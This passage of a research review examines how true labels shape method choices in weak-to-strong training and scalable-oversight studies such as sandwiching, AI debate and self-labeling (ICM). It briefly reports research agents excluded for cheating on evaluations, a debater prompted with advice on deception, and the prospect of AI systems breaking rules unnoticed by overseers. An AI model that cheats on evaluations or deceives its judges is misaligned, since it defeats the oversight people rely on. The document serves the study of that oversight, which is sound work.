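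This is good evidence that the agents found more than lucky runs, because luck on the chat test set would not carry over to mathematics. But Wen and colleagues allowed hyperparameter tuning on the new datasets, though not changes to the methods, and they don't say which labels guided the tuning. If the tuning used weak labels, 0.94 and 0.47 are fair estimates of what a user could get. If it used PGR scores, they result from oracle selection, and a user without true labels should expect less. Comparing the two kinds of tuning on the same datasets would settle this.

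The method that failed on code relies heavily on the student's judgments before any training, and these are much weaker on code than on mathematics. A user without true labels for code would have had to guess that they were weaker.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, with a dataset of preferences between chat answers. The best configuration improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, and the true gain is probably smaller because this was the best result among the configurations tried. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, well below the top result. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking the model only for a one-word choice between the two answers was too crude a way to use its judgment. They also concede that the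 agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents used to develop them.

A later Anthropic project separated validation from testing more carefully. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a different problem, reducing ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. The agents improved their methods against three to five benchmarks for each behavior and never saw the test examples. The researchers then chose among the leading methods using another benchmark, hidden from the agents, which they call a validation set. The final test used simulated conversations that had played no part in choosing a method.

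They also warn that an agent's top score is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150 scores. They excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs for cheating. For all ten behaviors, the method with the highest development score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In the final test, the chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison.

The approach also worked better on a production model. Anthropic reports that agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This problem was easier to automate than weak-to-strong training because public benchmarks already measure the ten behaviors. The agents could check their progress directly on the production model rather than relying on a method that had worked elsewhere.

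*Automating ML for Science* (2026) sets stricter rules for agents doing scientific machine learning. The agents' computing environment does not contain the test data, and only the human operator runs the final evaluation. If a task has no validation set, the agent must decide at the outset how it will select models, for example by setting aside part of the training data or fixing the number of training passes. These rules would have prevented the agents in the weak-to-strong study from using the test set as a validation set, but they assume that the training labels are reliable enough for model selection.

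### Students on unfamiliar data

Even a clean test set can mislead if it resembles the training data more than it resembles real use. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students to predict human preferences on one dataset, then tested them without retraining or tuning on others with the same general aim. Three of the datasets were about helpful answers and three were about harmless ones.

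The table shows the percentage of the time that a Llama student with 8 billion parameters picked the preferred answer after training on the HelpSteer3 dataset with a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. SEAM is an earlier method in which the student writes reasons that help the supervisor choose labels. ANCHOR, the team's method, penalizes training that moves the student's internal representations far from where they started.

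| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student, confidence loss | 71.9 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| Student, SEAM | 58.4 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Ceiling, trained on HelpSteer3's true labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

On HelpSteer3, ordinary training scored almost four points higher than the confidence loss, so a user with true validation labels from that dataset would choose ordinary training. On the other two datasets, it scored 6.6 and 2.8 points lower than the confidence loss. SEAM was by far the worst method on HelpSteer3 and the best on Anthropic Helpful. A user who validates on one dataset can therefore choose the wrong method for another, even when every label is correct.

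Weak supervision causes only a small part of the accuracy loss on unfamiliar data. Averaged over all combinations of datasets and models, an ordinary student was 6.4 points less accurate on a new dataset than a model trained on that dataset's true labels. A model trained on true labels from the original dataset was already 5.2 points behind. The remaining 1.15 points come from using weak labels. ANCHOR cut that part to 0.23 points but could do little to reduce the 5.2-point gap.

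ANCHOR's results also rely on some true labels. Le and colleagues tried three weights for its penalty on HelpSteer3's validation set, which has 1,771 examples set aside from the human-labeled data, and used the best one everywhere. The figures in the table come from the dataset and model family they used to choose the weight, so they may slightly overstate ANCHOR's performance. They did not retune the weight for the other datasets or the Qwen models. The best weight was also the smallest of the three, so an even smaller one might have worked better.

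The study also shows that PGR becomes erratic when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen supervisor was 71.05% accurate and the ceiling 71.31%. That gap of 0.26 points is about six of the 2,332 test examples, and the standard deviation of one score at that size is 0.9 points. ANCHOR's student scored 73.80%, which is a PGR of more than 10. Le and colleagues therefore also report the student's gain in accuracy over the supervisor, and papers that report only PGR should do the same.

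### Costly labels and labels that may not exist

In the earlier cases, true labels were expensive but obtainable, so researchers could count them all and compare a method with a model trained directly on them.

For a task beyond human ability, there may be nobody who can write the correct label. Some such tasks still have checkable answers, as when a computer verifies a proof that no person could have found. But for a question like whether a huge program does what its user intended, a supervisor may have only fallible judgments. There would then be no true labels for tuning, and the usual comparison would not apply, because anyone with enough true labels for the task would not need a weak supervisor. Nobody could calculate PGR either, since the ceiling requires a model trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues accept this and say they used true labels for scientific and evaluation purposes.

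Researchers can still develop a method on tasks with true labels and then apply it with the same settings to a task without them, as with FixMatch's borrowed threshold. Keeping GPT-4 and some of the language datasets out of development is a test of whether a method transfers this way. But people can label every held-out dataset, so a method might work on all of them and still fail on the tasks it is meant for.

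A chess experiment by the same team shows how this could happen. They trained models only on true solutions to easy puzzles, as rated by an online chess site, and tested them on puzzles of all levels. On average, the trained models beat the same models without this training. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, which are hard for most players, they did no better and sometimes slightly worse. A supervisor who could judge only easy puzzles would have concluded that the training helped, which would have been wrong for the hard ones.

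A supervisor can also make different kinds of mistakes on the development tasks than on the real one. Burns and colleagues added the weak label to the text of each question, so that the student could copy its supervisor perfectly. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, because they have learned from so much human writing. The confidence loss looked successful on tasks where the supervisor's mistakes were hard to imitate, and true labels from those tasks could not have shown how poorly it works when the mistakes are easy to imitate.

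EleutherAI concludes that people supervising superhuman models will need something like a validation set, with a signal more reliable than unaided human judgment. Burns and colleagues list properties that a user could measure without true labels. A good student should be able to disagree with its supervisor, learn the task without changing much, and answer related questions consistently. They leave open whether such measurements can reliably estimate how often a student is wrong. The agents' method with a PGR of 0.93 already trains for one kind of consistency, but the agents used the true labels to find out that it worked.

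## 2022 to 2026: True labels in scalable-oversight experiments

Weak-to-strong training requires a model to improve on labels that stay weak, whereas research on scalable oversight aims to improve the labels by helping people judge work that they could not judge unaided. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several other methods, including self-critique, in which a model writes criticisms that help a person evaluate an answer. To test whether these methods help, researchers need tasks that the judge cannot do alone but someone else can check.

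### Sandwiching

In *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to find such tasks. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into an experimental design called sandwiching. The model is more capable at the task than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or their writings, and the experts then score the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature.

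| Stage | Who decides | May they use expert answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts, training data and settings | Non-experts | No |
| Deciding that the model is good enough | Non-experts | No |
| Scoring the finished model | Experts | Yes |
| Revising the oversight method after seeing the score | Researchers | Yes, but the scored questions then act as a validation set |

Expert answers used only to score a method don't affect how well it works. If researchers use those scores to choose between versions of the method, the answers influence which version they keep, and that version's score will be partly due to luck.

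Fresh questions would remove that luck, but not any real improvement from expert feedback. People overseeing a model that outperforms every expert would have no such feedback, so Bowman and colleagues aim for methods that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt. The best test of this is to apply the method, unchanged, to a new task.

Their experiment was less strict than the design. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model while answering exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) or questions about a long story they had five minutes to read (QuALITY).

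| Condition | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

After each question, the researchers showed participants the correct answer, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model were effective. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removes a central difficulty of oversight, which is knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. The feedback may not have helped much, since average accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work.

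They also dropped the best unaided participant from each group of five, because people who score 84% or 89% alone don't count as non-experts. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, leaving less room for the model to help. They took all the questions from the benchmarks' validation sets and ran no separate test afterward.

### Four experiments, one set of questions

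The same audit applies to later work. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on QuALITY in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the test to nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label its own training data in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried related methods on harder datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

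| Study | Chosen without true labels | Chosen with true labels | Basis not stated | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Debaters' prompts, human judges | Model that ranks arguments, judge's prompt (in part) | Changes between pilot rounds | Yes, on unseen questions |
| Kenton and colleagues | Most prompts, adapted from Khan and colleagues | None disclosed | Number of rounds, number of candidate arguments | No separate tuning questions described |
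| Wen and colleagues | Weight α in the scoring formula | Number of starting labels (apparently) | Learning rates, training passes | Separate test questions, but no account of whether early trials used them |
| Canavan and colleagues | Training of the unsupervised probes | Layer and sign of the probes | | Held-out questions, but see the probes' sign |

### Choosing debaters by how often they win

Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model, GPT-4-Turbo in the main runs, read a story and argue for different answers over three rounds. The judge could not see the story but could see which quotations a program had verified. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% with no help; model judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. In "consultancy", where a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, human judges were right 78% of the time and model judges 54%.

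They chose the debaters' prompts by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's side, averaged over both assignments. Nobody needs the true answer to compute it. To compare many debaters, they converted win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use:

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

A 100-point rating advantage means winning about 64% of debates. The rating tournaments used 291 questions, and the judge's accuracy was measured on 400 others.

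Choosing by accuracy would have been worse even with plenty of labels. A debater defending the wrong answer sometimes conceded, which made the judge's task easy and raised accuracy. When Khan and colleagues gave that debater a special prompt with advice on deception, accuracy improved, usually because the debater gave itself away. A user without labels could not have used that prompt, because they would not know which debater was defending the wrong answer.

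They also selected human judges without using true labels, citing Perez and colleagues' 2021 argument. They trained 30 people on easier articles with the answers shown, then kept 21 based on how often each person agreed with the others on hard questions and how well each explained their decisions. Ranking the judges by accuracy afterwards gave very similar results.

True labels also influenced other design choices. In the main runs, each debater generated 16 versions of every argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues matched this model to the judge "to maximise debate accuracy", although Elo ratings favored the same choice. They also revised the judge's prompt until the judge discounted unverified quotations, which they checked by altering the correct or the incorrect debater's quotations and measuring the change in accuracy. They could have checked this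 without labels by testing whether the judge changed its answer when either debater lost its verified quotations.

Before the final test, they ran seven pilot rounds with human judges, collecting 2,362 judgments and changing models, prompts and word limits. They give the purpose of each round but not the measure they used to decide which changes to keep. If they used accuracy, the gain was probably small, because debate accuracy with GPT-4 debaters stayed between 86% and 92% throughout. The 47 questions in the final test were new to the judges.

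The choice of task probably mattered more. In earlier work, the team had found that debate lowered accuracy on nine of ten benchmarks when the judge and debaters were the same model with the same information. They recommended QuALITY because the judge has to rely on the debaters there. QuALITY is a sensible benchmark for studying debate, but the team needed true labels to identify it, and success on new QuALITY questions does not show that debate works on other tasks.

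### Debate on other tasks

Kenton and colleagues ran that test on 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks but compared less favorably with a judge answering directly. When only the debaters could read an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but letting the judge read the article helped more.

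On five text-only tasks with no hidden article, debate significantly helped only one judge, GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037). Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and the other two judges did better without debate. Much of the gain on QuALITY therefore depended on the article being hidden from the judge. Someone considering debate for a new task would need true labels for that task to know whether asking the judge directly would work better.

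For QuALITY, Kenton and colleagues reused the 400 questions on which Khan and colleagues had measured accuracy. The other eight tasks were a fairer test of the borrowed prompts. Kenton and colleagues do not explain why they chose three rounds, four candidate arguments and a judge that answers without reasoning first. When they varied these settings, most made little difference, and having the judge reason first either left accuracy about the same or reduced it. Undisclosed tuning of these settings could therefore have added little to the results.

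Later debate studies moved to questions on which judges already hold opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the corresponding human judges. Anyone who picks model judges for other COVID-19 claims because of this result is relying on the true labels used to measure accuracy. As with any borrowed setting, this is legitimate if the new claims resemble the old ones.

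*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers ten scientific and technological discoveries and controls for judges who already knew the answers. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.61% after it (p = 0.028). On related subtopics it rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence that the benefit transfers, although the paper presents it as such. The subtopic percentages are consistent with 45 and 52 correct answers out of 89, a difference of seven.

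### Labels that a model makes for itself

Wen and colleagues tried to do without a human judge. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another:

score = α · Σ log P(label i | example i, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

Labeling answer A better than B and also B better than A is one example of a contradiction. The search starts with eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, the model labels another example based on the existing labels, and a program repairs any contradictions. The program keeps the new label if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels.

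The table shows test accuracy for models fine-tuned on different labels. The last column is for contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method that searches the model's activations for a direction along which a statement and its opposite get opposite scores.

| Task | Human-provided labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
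| Choosing the better chat answer (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The labels in the first column are the benchmark's true labels for the first two tasks and one ordinary annotator's judgments for Alpaca. A fourth task was to guess from a blog post whether its writer was a man or a woman. ICM reached 79.7% on this task, compared with 80.5% with true labels and 60% for human guessers.

Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good, so they reran the method on files with the labels removed, and a coauthor reproduced the findings with separate code. These checks rule out true labels leaking into the algorithm, but they cannot show whether the labels influenced the researchers' choices.

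Wen and colleagues started α at 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was rejecting too many labels, which a user could also do because it requires no validation data. They may have used true labels in choosing to begin with eight starting labels, since they justify the choice partly by saying that starting with none gives near-random performance, which only true labels could reveal. They list the learning rates and the three training passes without saying how they chose them.

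The ICM paper also gave CCS an advantage by reporting the best accuracy CCS reached over all model layers and both possible signs. This oracle selection makes ICM's lead more convincing.

The largest experiment used ICM's labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model graded the assistants, so this result is a less direct measure than accuracy against true labels.

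*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) classes both ICM and debate as ways of making a model's answers more coherent. It describes this coherence step as unsupervised but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised. A label budget should likewise cover the whole pipeline.

### Harder datasets and silent failures

ICM can find only concepts that the model already treats as important. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. Its score does not depend on true labels, so a user could not rely on it to reveal the failure.

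Canavan and colleagues looked for more realistic failures. They tested CCS along with a relative of ICM that needs less compute and several other methods, some of them trained on labels from an easier task. When they added a remark to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy, while extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods. When the prompt asked whether a political claim was true, nearly all the methods' answers matched the claim's political leaning better than its truth.

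In another test, the methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe example scores higher than a randomly chosen malicious one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Only the method trained on an easier labeled task exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

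The team used true labels to set up some of its own methods. For the probes, which read answers from a model's internal activations, it used the layer where CCS did best on the original mathematics problems. Unsupervised training also doesn't determine which end of a probe's scale means "true", so the team chose the sign with the higher AUROC. With the wrong sign, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would score 0.25. A user without labels would need another way to choose the sign. The methods failed even with this help, which strengthens the team's main finding.

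### Labels for scoring and labels for choosing

The argument for using true labels in oversight research is that overseers cannot reliably tell when oversight has failed. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, access to the model raised participants' average confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy reached 75%. When their combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Researchers have also used true labels to show that debate often does no better than a direct answer and that a stray remark can mislead an unsupervised method.

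One reason to keep true labels out of a method's own choices is that its eventual users will have to make those choices without them. If a probe needs true labels to determine which direction means "true", a high score overstates how well it will work for those users. Khan and colleagues' experiments give a practical reason as well, since scoring debaters by accuracy rewarded them for conceding, while scoring them by win rate did not.

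Researchers probably cannot keep true labels from having any influence on their methods, because they read one another's scores. Kenton and colleagues' prompts, for example, came from a team that had already seen which tasks suited debate. RAFT's organizers keep test labels private, which limits how often a team can consult them but does not erase what the team already knows. A workable rule is to let true labels guide choices on some tasks, then freeze the method and score it once on others.

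As in weak-to-strong experiments, every task in such a test has an answer key, which real tasks may lack. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. No one could check the method on real cases, and a failure might go unnoticed until it did serious harm. They recommend testing on datasets that share the expected difficulties of the real task, such as rare violations or misleading cues. This makes the test more informative, but researchers can include only the difficulties they anticipate.
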